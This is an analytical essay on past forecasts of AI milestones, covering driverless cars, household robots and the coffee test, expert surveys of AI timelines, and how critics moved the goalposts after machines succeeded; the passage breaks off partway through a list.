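The cars are driverless, but the service still relies on people who help them remotely. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff in California handled 161,824 stops in which a car needed help, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo says these workers advise the software while it continues to drive. Their help may explain part of the safety record, since a car can stop for advice rather than proceed on a guess.

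The cars also drive only in areas the company has chosen. In Las Vegas, Waymo's area covered 24 square miles in October 2026. None of the five cities in the safety comparison gets much snow, so the crash rates can't show how well the cars would drive on icy roads.

Freeways, which the human baseline leaves out, have been a problem. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that Waymo issued a recall in June 2026, carried out as a software update, after 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had stopped using freeways in May and began returning to them at the end of July.

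In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then took its cars off freeways throughout the United States. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It was still working on a remedy when it issued another recall that month, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

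Federal regulators are investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after a software update that was supposed to prevent them. The regulators are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

A second November recall involved a traffic officer, like the one in Levy and Murnane's example. A Waymo followed the officer's hand signals at an intersection, then briefly lost sight of the officer and had a collision. The company finished updating the software on 6 November, twenty-two years after the book came out.

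## Housework in an unfamiliar home

Driverless cars arrived late, but household robots are much further behind schedule. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", which would have included housework by 1985.

In an interview published in English in July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak agreed that intelligent machines were coming, though very slowly, but said "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". He argued that people need ten or twenty years to learn everything the job involves, from getting around a house to recognising a coffee machine, and that "you can't program these things, you have to learn it".

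Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post that quotes the interview at length, objected that a complex task can still be programmed. Deep Blue, for example, never had to learn chess because its programmers learned it instead. Wozniak has turned out to be right about the need for learning, since the most capable household robots learn from recordings of chores, but he wrongly assumed that a machine couldn't learn that way.

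### From a remark to a test

People now treat the remark as a test of human-level AI, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes as "often attributed" to Wozniak. But in 2007 he was denying that it could happen, not proposing a test. The rules came from a workshop in Tennessee around 2009, where a participant from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technologies, wrote them down. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home and has to:

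1. ring or knock, and explain itself to a householder who has agreed to the test but knows nothing special about robots;
2. find the kitchen;
3. find the coffee and the equipment;
4. make the coffee to the householder's taste, perhaps pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup;
5. serve it in another room.

The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The participant guessed that a ten-year-old could do the task in the vast majority of homes after a week's practice.

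The test is useful because a robot that can cope with any kitchen should be able to learn other chores too. Anyone who only wanted coffee could build a coffee maker into the robot, according to the same account. Wozniak later warmed to the idea. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup, and suggested it as a goal for a 15-year-old.

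### Twenty-five minutes a towel

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never seen before. The robot picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras and looked for a corner. Once it held two neighbouring corners, it stretched the towel out, folded it on a table and put it on a stack.

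The robot succeeded with all fifty towels in the main test, but took an average of nearly 25 minutes per towel. Fifty successes in a row are good evidence of reliability, because a robot with a 94% success rate would manage that less than one time in twenty. But the program depended on finding the corners of a rectangle, so it would not have worked on a shirt, let alone a coffee pot.

Sixteen years later, the French company Gobano Robotics had a robot fold white towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports the company's figures of a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's output. If a worker takes ten seconds per towel, the robot takes about fifteen, which is a hundred times as fast as the Berkeley robot. At a 99.5% success rate, a robot would fold fifty towels without a failure only 78% of the time, so the improvement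 is mostly in speed. Gobano's robot is also purpose-built and works in a laundry rather than a home.

### The dishwasher forecast

When Yudkowsky asked a panel what nobody could do within two years, one answer was "a robot puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them". No robot appears to have done this reliably by January 2019, the probable deadline, so the forecast was correct.

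It was also a safer choice than the other answer, Winograd schemas, which AI solved within a year of the deadline. Even in April 2025, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues) described earlier attempts to have robots apply learned skills in new places as relatively simple, typically lasting less than a minute and often with low success rates.

The panellist didn't say that the kitchen had to be unfamiliar, though. A machine built for one dishwasher and one set of plates would have counted, and a company might have managed that with enough money. One reason nobody built one may be that it would have had too few customers.

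### Why hands lagged behind eyes

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He thought seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution had refined those skills over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and feels hard because we aren't very good at it.

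Housework fits this observation well. A child can fetch a cup from an unfamiliar kitchen but can't beat a Go professional, and machines mastered Go first. The observation fits photo recognition less well. Telling cats from dogs in photographs is pure perception, yet computers matched people at it in 2014, two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The supply of training data explains both cases better. People had already put billions of photographs and sentences on the web, but almost nobody records how hard their fingers press on a glass, so robot companies have to make such recordings themselves. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job" (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who steers a robot by remote control and can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

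Programs can also make their own data by practising, as AlphaZero did at Go. This is harder for housework, because a simulator can reproduce a Go board exactly but can only approximate a wet plate or a crumpled shirt. Practising with real plates is slow, and the robot breaks some of them.

Handling objects also takes a sense of touch, because a camera can't measure how tightly a hand is gripping. 1X's home robot NEO has touch sensors in its hands and can control how hard they squeeze. But Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

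### A language model with arms

Most of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs camera images and joint positions with the robot's next movement, and the model learns to predict that movement much as a language model predicts the next word.

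π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, does this in two stages. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the plate". It then works out the next short sequence of movements:

P(task, movement | view, instruction) = P(task | view, instruction) × P(movement | view, task)

Here "view" includes the images and the joint positions. The last term leaves out the original instruction because the reason for picking up the plate doesn't affect how the arm should do it. To produce a movement, the model starts with random numbers and corrects them in several steps until they describe a smooth path.

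This split lets the model learn each stage from different material. Pictures and text from the web help it identify the drying rack on a counter, and recordings of other robots, some of them bolted to a laboratory table, help it learn to grip. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training came from mobile robots doing housework. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in real homes, equivalent to about ten weeks of full-time work for one operator.

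The robot then worked in homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills, made beds and hung up towels, and could clean a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes after a single general instruction. According to Black and colleagues, no robot that had learned the whole task from data had done this before. Making coffee takes less time, but it involves hot water and more precise pouring. The researchers called their result a "proof of concept", so it shows that a robot can clean an unfamiliar kitchen, but not that a household could depend on it.

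### How often the robots succeed

Other tests show reliability better, although they did not take place in homes. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four published models on cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, performed best.

| Model | Success in the familiar set-up | Success with new objects |
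|---|---|---|
| π0 | about 72% | about 58% |
| ACT | 48% | 5% |
| OpenVLA and RDT-1B | about 13% | 6% to 7% |

ACT learned only from demonstrations of the chores and could do almost nothing with new objects. That suggests broader training helped π0, but OpenVLA and RDT-1B also had broad training and did badly even with familiar objects.

*VLA-REPLICA* (May 2026) is a benchmark that uses cheap equipment so that other laboratories can repeat its tests. In conditions that differed from its training, one model succeeded in 29% of trials in one setting and 27% in another. It put bread on a plate about three times in four, and folded a towel in 73% of trials in the first setting and 47% in the second. It did worst when it had to count. It never shook pepper the requested number of times, and it put the right number of blocks into a box in none of fifteen trials in the first setting and two of fifteen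 in the second. A robot with that weakness would struggle to add two spoonfuls of coffee and one of sugar on request.

These rates are too low for a job with many steps. If making coffee takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 72% of the time, it will finish only about 4% of the time. If it notices every failure and can try each step up to three times, it will finish about 80% of the time. This is why Gobano stresses that its robot recognises and corrects its own mistakes. Retrying doesn't help, though, when a mistake can't be undone, such as breaking the cup.

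Apple has reported a higher figure. A robot using its HALO system, trained in 1,000 virtual homes, succeeded 91% of the time in unfamiliar real interiors, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). The Polish headline says Apple cured household machines of blindness, so the result probably has more to do with seeing a room than with handling the objects in it.

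### Who is controlling the robot?

Videos make household robots look more capable than these tests do. On 5 December 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) described a video of a robot that makes a burger and then cleans up. The company filmed it in one take and sped it up fourfold. A single take rules out hidden cuts, but it doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed or whether a person was controlling the robot.

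Many companies don't say whether the robot in a video is working by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was working by itself, though such statements are only the company's own claim. Five came with no information either way.

Tau Robotics also cleans homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, but only for selected applicants, ABC News reported in July (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). The company usually sends two robots, and a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026). A person in a virtual-reality headset also controls NEO for some chores.

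If a person can clean a kitchen by operating a robot remotely, the robot's arms and hands are good enough for the job, and it lacks only the software. These sessions can also give developers the recordings they lack. But they don't show whether the robot could do the work alone, and the operators do far more than Waymo's remote staff, who only give advice.

### Has a robot passed the coffee test?

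| Version of the claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A robot makes a cup of coffee | Done by January 2024 |
| A robot makes coffee unaided in a kitchen it has never seen | No known trial, but robots have done longer chores in new homes |
| A robot passes the full test, from the front door to serving the cup, in most homes | Not done |

Wozniak's "never" was wrong if taken literally. In January 2024 Figure's humanoid robot operated a Keurig capsule machine by itself after learning from videos of people doing it. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described a robot arm that followed spoken requests for coffee and adjusted when things in the kitchen moved. Neither robot had to find its way around a stranger's house, which Wozniak had stressed.

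Robots were first shown doing housework in unfamiliar homes in April 2025, but they have not yet passed the full test, matched human performance, or come into ordinary use without a remote operator. The test would require less testing than proving that a car is safe. If a robot made coffee in 29 randomly chosen homes in a row, with every attempt counted, that would show with 95% confidence that it succeeds in more than 90% of such homes.

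## How good the informal forecasts were

Machines can now do most of the eight tasks, but few of the people who said this was far away gave a date, so their forecasts are hard to score. The last column of the table shows the number of calendar years from each claim to parity.

| Task | Claim | Stated horizon | First demonstration | Parity | Ordinary use | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
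| Image CAPTCHAs | Elson and colleagues, 2007 | None, "barring a major advance" | 2008 | 2014 | By 2014 | 7 |
| Go | Hut, 1997 | 100 years, maybe longer | 2015 | 2016 | By 2019 | 19 |
| Transcribing conversation | Fortner, 2010 | None | Before 2010 | 2016 or 2017 | About 2020 | 6 or 7 |
| Translation | Wikipedia, about 2012 | Not before human-level AI | 2018 | 2019, for one language pair | By 2018, for the gist | About 7 |
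| Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2011 | None | About 2018 | 2019 | Does not apply | 8 |
| Explaining a funny photograph | Karpathy, 2012 | None | 2023 | Unknown, but not by 2023 | 2023, for descriptions | At least 11 |
| City driving | Levy and Murnane, 2004 | None | 2007 or 2010 | 2025 | 2020, in part of Phoenix | 21 |
| Housework | Wozniak, 2007 | Never | 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | More than 19 |

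Four of these claims verifiably failed. Hut was off by at least 81 years. A program passed the 60% ceiling for Asirra within months, without any major advance. Translation reached parity in one language pair long before human-level AI, and Wozniak said "never," but a robot worked a capsule coffee machine in January 2024. The other four speakers gave no time frame. Levesque's group thought Winograd schemas were far beyond the programs of 2011, and was arguably right, since programs took another eight years to solve them.

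Two of the eight tasks have no parity date, so the median interval can only be narrowed to between 9.5 and 13.5 years. The median is halfway between the fourth and fifth shortest intervals. The fourth is eight years, and the fifth is either the photograph task's, at eleven years or more, or Go's, at nineteen.

Even that range depends on whose claim represents each task. If Coulom's "maybe ten years" from 2014 replaces Hut's forecast for Go, the median falls to 7.5 years. If Hut's forecast stays and Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument represents translation, the median rises to between 15 and 20 years. Each interval starts when somebody happened to make a quotable claim, so the median doesn't indicate how long the next task will take. Still, the tasks in this set that were called "far away" often fell in about a decade.

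### Where the reasoning failed

Several sceptics assumed that a machine would have to do the task as people do. Levesque's group expected a program to need something like thinking to work out what a pronoun refers to, and two of its three members later called this their main mistake. Karpathy suspected that a machine would need a body to understand a scene, and Hofstadter suspected that it would need experience of life to translate well.

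The forecasters were often right that the machine would need a lot of knowledge, and wrong about how it would get it. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls assuming in 1983 that people would have to build the connection between words and meaning into a machine. Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said in a 2018 lecture that language systems work much better if they start with no linguistic knowledge. He added that they end up with plenty of it, "but it wasn't put in by people".

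Wright's assumption is also an example of another common error, mistaking the limits of one method for the limits of the task. Levy and Murnane could not imagine anyone writing the rules for a left turn, and they were probably right, but engineers could instead train a system on examples. Fortner saw that the old speech recognisers had little room left to improve and concluded that the same was true of speech recognition in general. Hut based a hundred-year forecast on what Go programs could do in 1997.

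Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described this error in 1963 when he remarked that people predict faster trains and overlook the possibility of aeroplanes. Luke Muehlhauser quotes him in a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy of old AI forecasts. Muehlhauser also found that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 attack on AI made him unpopular in the field, was largely correct in his criticisms of the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods, so a reader who took him literally would have drawn a much stronger conclusion than his argument supported.

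Leaving out dates and probabilities was a different kind of error. It made it impossible to tell how wrong the forecasts were, though it didn't make them wrong. Yudkowsky's two-year limit in 2017 shows how a deadline can help, since the two researchers who answered chose modest claims and both were right.

The promoters of driverless cars made the opposite mistake. They took a good demonstration as a sign that most of the work was done, when they had yet to deal with the rare situations that make driving dangerous.

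### Trends and hunches

People who extrapolated a trend did better than people who relied on a hunch, though there are only a handful of each. Hsu projected the growth of computing power and gave the right date for Go, but not the right method. Huang projected the fall in speech-transcription errors and expected parity a few years later than it came. Bostrom extended the yearly improvement of Go programs, and his forecast was about eight years too late.

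Expertise alone helped less. Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the same date for Go as Coulom, who had written the leading program. Hut, an astrophysicist, was off by at least 81 years, but the vision experts whom Microsoft polled about cats and dogs were proved wrong within six months. Bar-Hillel was also an expert, as one of the first machine translation researchers.

A trend can mislead too. Fortner also extrapolated from one, but he used a flat line that ended in 2002 and left out a later line that was still improving.

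### One cause behind most of the misses

The eight missed forecasts are weaker evidence that sceptics about AI are usually wrong than eight independent misses would be, because deep learning played a part in nearly all of these tasks. It brought programs to human parity at Go, transcription, translation, Winograd schemas and telling cats from dogs. It also let them explain pictures, and it controls the most capable household robots. Someone in 2010 who failed to foresee deep learning would have been wrong about most of the list.

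Suppose, for illustration, that in 2010 each of the eight "far away" tasks had a 20% chance of being solved within a decade. If the tasks were independent, the chance of all eight being solved would be 0.2 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 390,000, so anyone who saw it happen should conclude that 20% was far too low. If all eight depended on one invention, the chance would be 20%, and seeing it happen would be only mildly surprising.

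The eight cases are only partly independent. Golle beat Asirra with methods from the 1990s, so deep learning played no part in that missed forecast, and driving needed better sensors and years of testing as well as deep learning. Still, the eight cases probably provide no more evidence than two or three independent ones would.

The shared cause doesn't fully excuse the sceptics, because anyone who says a whole list of tasks is out of reach should allow for the possibility that a single method will work on many of them.

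### Which forecasts people remember

The selection effect is a bigger problem, because it affects which forecasts people hear about. A hundred-year forecast that failed after nineteen years makes a good story, but people rarely write about a researcher who correctly said in 2007 that some task was a long way off.

Suppose people made 100 such claims and 20 turned out wrong. If writers remember half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, a collector will find ten wrong and eight right. More than half of the collection will be wrong, although four-fifths of the original claims were right. Adding more anecdotes doesn't help, because they are selected in the same way.

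Selection can also favor forecasts that were too optimistic. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls "the loudest public predictions" about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked four as missed, all of them too optimistic. The misses include Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the site tracks the loudest predictions, these five are no more representative of forecasts in general than the eight doubts that proved wrong.

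The remedy is to take a list written before the outcomes were known and follow every item on it, including the dull ones.

### A list written in advance

Katja Grace (2016), of the research group AI Impacts, began a list of tasks that AI could not yet do on 30 March 2016 by asking readers for examples. She wrote that beating a top Go player would have been a good example "until recently"; AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two weeks earlier.

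The final list had 32 tasks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put these to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, as they describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, 352 people replied, about a fifth of those invited. For each task, at least 24 of them estimated when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

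Several of the eight cases are on the list in some form. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the full wording, which is stricter than most informal claims. The transcription task requires handling various accents in a noisy place, and the laundry task requires folding as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. The Go task allows a program only as many practice games as a top player has had, perhaps 50,000, whereas AlphaGo had played something like a hundred million.

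Researchers repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions. The median dates for both surveys and the outcomes up to 2023 in the table below come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The later outcomes are based on events since then.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
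| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Probably by 2025 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 2066 | 2037 | Mostly, by 2026 |

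The running race is the 2016 panel's most striking success. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot called Flash, steering itself, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. At Flash's pace, five kilometres would take just under twelve minutes, which no person has done. A year earlier, all the robots that finished the same event took more than two and a half hours, so a forecast based only on that result would probably have been for a much later date.

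The panel's forecast for laundry, by contrast, was too early. The date it gave passed about five years ago, but Gobano's robot folds only towels, and does so more slowly than a worker.

Patrick Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to be done by then, and he judged that ten were. Progress on writing text and code had been faster than they expected, and progress on games and robotics had been slower.

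Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for a task that was done and 0 for one that wasn't. Lower is better, and a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.25 if they had expected every task to take 1.2 times as long, and 0.24 if they had expected each to take that much less time, so they had the general pace about right.

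It is harder to judge how well the researchers predicted which tasks would fall first. Ten of the 32 tasks (31%) had fallen, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. That comparison is unfair to the researchers, because nobody knew the 31% figure in 2016 and Levermore's method rounds most of their probabilities down. When he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. Shuffling worsened the score more than getting the pace wrong by a factor of 1.2 did, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would fall first.

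Deciding whether a forecast came true also requires judgment. Levermore did not think AI could yet write the history essay, but Alexander counted it as done a few months later.

### How the experts revised their dates

Alexander at first found the 2016 panel's record astonishingly good, because AI achieved six tasks before the panel's median dates and six after. He changed his mind when he looked at the 2022 survey. By the time he wrote, AI had done nine of the tasks on that survey's list, all before the new median dates. For eight of the nine, respondents had put the chance of success that soon below 10%.

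AI had already done some of those tasks when the researchers answered the survey. A program had beaten champions at poker in 2019, yet the 2022 panel expected that to happen in 2027. The question may have misled them, since people don't expect a survey to ask when something will happen if it already has. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, according to the people who judged the outcomes, did five more of the tasks. The panel had expected those to take between four and ten years.

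Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real forecast and gave an interval that sounded reasonable, such as six years for something hard but possible. Someone who always answers "six years" will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Between those two surveys, the median task's date slipped by three years, half as much as it would have if everyone had repeated the same interval. If Alexander is right, part of the 2016 panel's success was luck, because the tasks that sounded five to ten years away happened to be about that far away.

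The answers also changed with the wording. Levermore notes that researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song said ten years, while those asked for the chance of it within ten years said 27.5%. If researchers had held a settled view, the second answer would have been about 50%.

ChatGPT changed expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Compared with a year earlier, the dates by which researchers expected AI to manage 32 tasks had moved closer for 21 and further away for 11. On average, they had moved one year closer. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years.

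They still misjudged mathematics badly. In the same survey, they predicted that AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. When more than a thousand researchers answered again in December 2024, the median was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Selective choice of examples can't explain this error of more than twenty years, because the specialists gave probabilities and the list of their forecasts is complete.

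### The record of over-optimism

Forecasters have also often expected AI progress too soon, and Muehlhauser places the worst of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 Good had moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

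Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate this record. Simon's famous forecast, made by 1960, was that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, which describes housework quite well. Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

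Here too, the surviving sample is lopsided. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers in the field gave no forecast. Muehlhauser thinks the doubters may have had less reason to write one down.

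Armstrong and Sotala studied an earlier version of this collection in 2012. They found that more than a third of the forecasters, whenever they were writing, predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, and that experts' dates were much like everyone else's. This resembles the pattern Alexander saw in the surveys, and it gives little reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists in the collection.

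The roboticist Rodney Brooks deserves more attention because he published dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored them publicly every New Year's Day since. His caution about driverless cars has held up better than carmakers' promises at the time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him, and adds new predictions on subjects including humanoid robots and language models.

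Many of Brooks's dates are "no earlier than" dates, so those predictions fail if the event comes early, but not if it comes very late or never. A long list of them is a good test of whether the enthusiasts expected progress too soon, but a poor test of whether Brooks expected it too late. Later in 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks retired the original tables. He explained that few dates were left to check and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. He will continue the yearly updates on three sets of technologies.

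### Forecasts since 2025

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

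Todd underestimated AI progress too. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also predicted 23% on a programming test by the same deadline, and AI scored 53% a year early. He says one reason was that he expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to the older trend. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial, although on many tests it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

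Forecasters did better in other reviews. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. These forecasts covered less than a year, which leaves less time for a trend to change.

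A few people have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. That is closer than most cautious forecasts came. The scenario also underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

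Some cautious forecasts have also been right. The forum review *2025 in AI predictions* marks one such forecast as correct. It concerned a list of difficult tasks, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The reviewer judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but could not pass any four of the tasks.

Both the complete lists and the eight anecdotes show that AI could mostly do desk work in language, code and mathematics sooner than people expected. Since 2022, this has been as true for experts who gave probabilities as for columnists who didn't. But the errors in the complete lists are smaller than those in the anecdotes. Hut's error of 81 years or more is not typical, and outside mathematics the 2016 panel was usually off by five years or less.

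Both kinds of evidence are mixed for robots and vehicles. Driverless cars and household robots came later than their makers promised, and Levermore found in 2023 that robotics was progressing more slowly than experts had forecast, but the running robot arrived on time. The economy has changed more slowly than test scores. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

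## How the goalposts moved afterward

When a program passed one of these tests, people tended to decide that the test had measured something other than intelligence. Few concluded that machines had become intelligent. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI, that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was a "chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016).

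Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler made a remark that people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". On the *CV* page of his website, Tesler says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about a research field that loses credit for its successes. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and who therefore have to deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence.

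Changing the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it is called the AI effect. The term describes how people behave but doesn't show that they are wrong, since some tests do turn out to be poor measures of intelligence.

### Chess came first

Douglas Hofstadter quoted Tesler's line in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and also made a forecast about chess, which Davis reproduces in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He expected a program that good to have general intelligence, and thought it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He argued that real intelligence requires the ability to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and that a program with that ability would not limit itself to chess.

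After Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared the machine to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. He said music and literature were different because they require a soul, and that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

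Deep Blue's 1997 victory didn't change this view. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said in a 2013 Atlantic profile, which The Dish excerpted in *An Architect Of A.I* (2013).

A machine champion shows that either chess doesn't require thought or machines can think, but chess alone can't show which. Hofstadter, having admitted his mistake, kept his opinion of machines and lowered his opinion of chess. *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay in Time, departed a little from both beliefs. It held that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot, but also that machines could do all sorts of things people had thought only minds could do.

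Drew McDermott, who had also been wrong about chess, agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, because it could do only one thing. But he rejected the common complaint that it searched millions of positions "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that brain cells don't understand chess either. He also pointed out that although nobody is aware of using a hidden Markov model to recognise a word, people have no idea how they recognise words, so they can't rule it out. The same reply works against anyone who dismisses a language model simply because it calculates probabilities.

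### Four responses

Moving the goalposts means replacing or tightening a test after a machine has passed it, so that passing no longer counts. People responded to machines' progress on the eight tasks in four ways, and some of these responses fit that description much better than others.

One way to move the goalposts is to deny afterward that the result counts. David Autor did this in 2014 when he argued that Google's cars drove on prepared maps and not on roads. The cars did depend on their maps, but the original difficulty was judging what to do about other traffic, which maps don't show.

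Another response is to make the same test harder, as CAPTCHA designers did each time a program could solve the current version. They had good reason to, because they needed to keep bots out and weren't trying to settle what intelligence is.

The third is to point to a doubt that somebody raised before the result. Winograd schemas are the best example, and Hofstadter's 2011 email was one of several warnings. Kocijan and colleagues recall that Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, questioned Leora Morgenstern after she presented the challenge at a 2012 conference. He said that challenges usually get solved sooner or later, and asked whether she and her co-authors would be convinced that a program was intelligent if it solved this one. In 2015 Dan Weld, another AI researcher, argued that people always find a way to game a narrow test without making real progress. Kocijan and colleagues concede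 that all these critics were right.

The last is to build a new test around an observed weakness. Translation researchers did this when they switched from single sentences to whole documents.

### Telling revision from evasion

Three questions separate a fair revision from an excuse:

1. Did the person state the doubt before the result came in?
2. Does the new test come with a result that would satisfy them?
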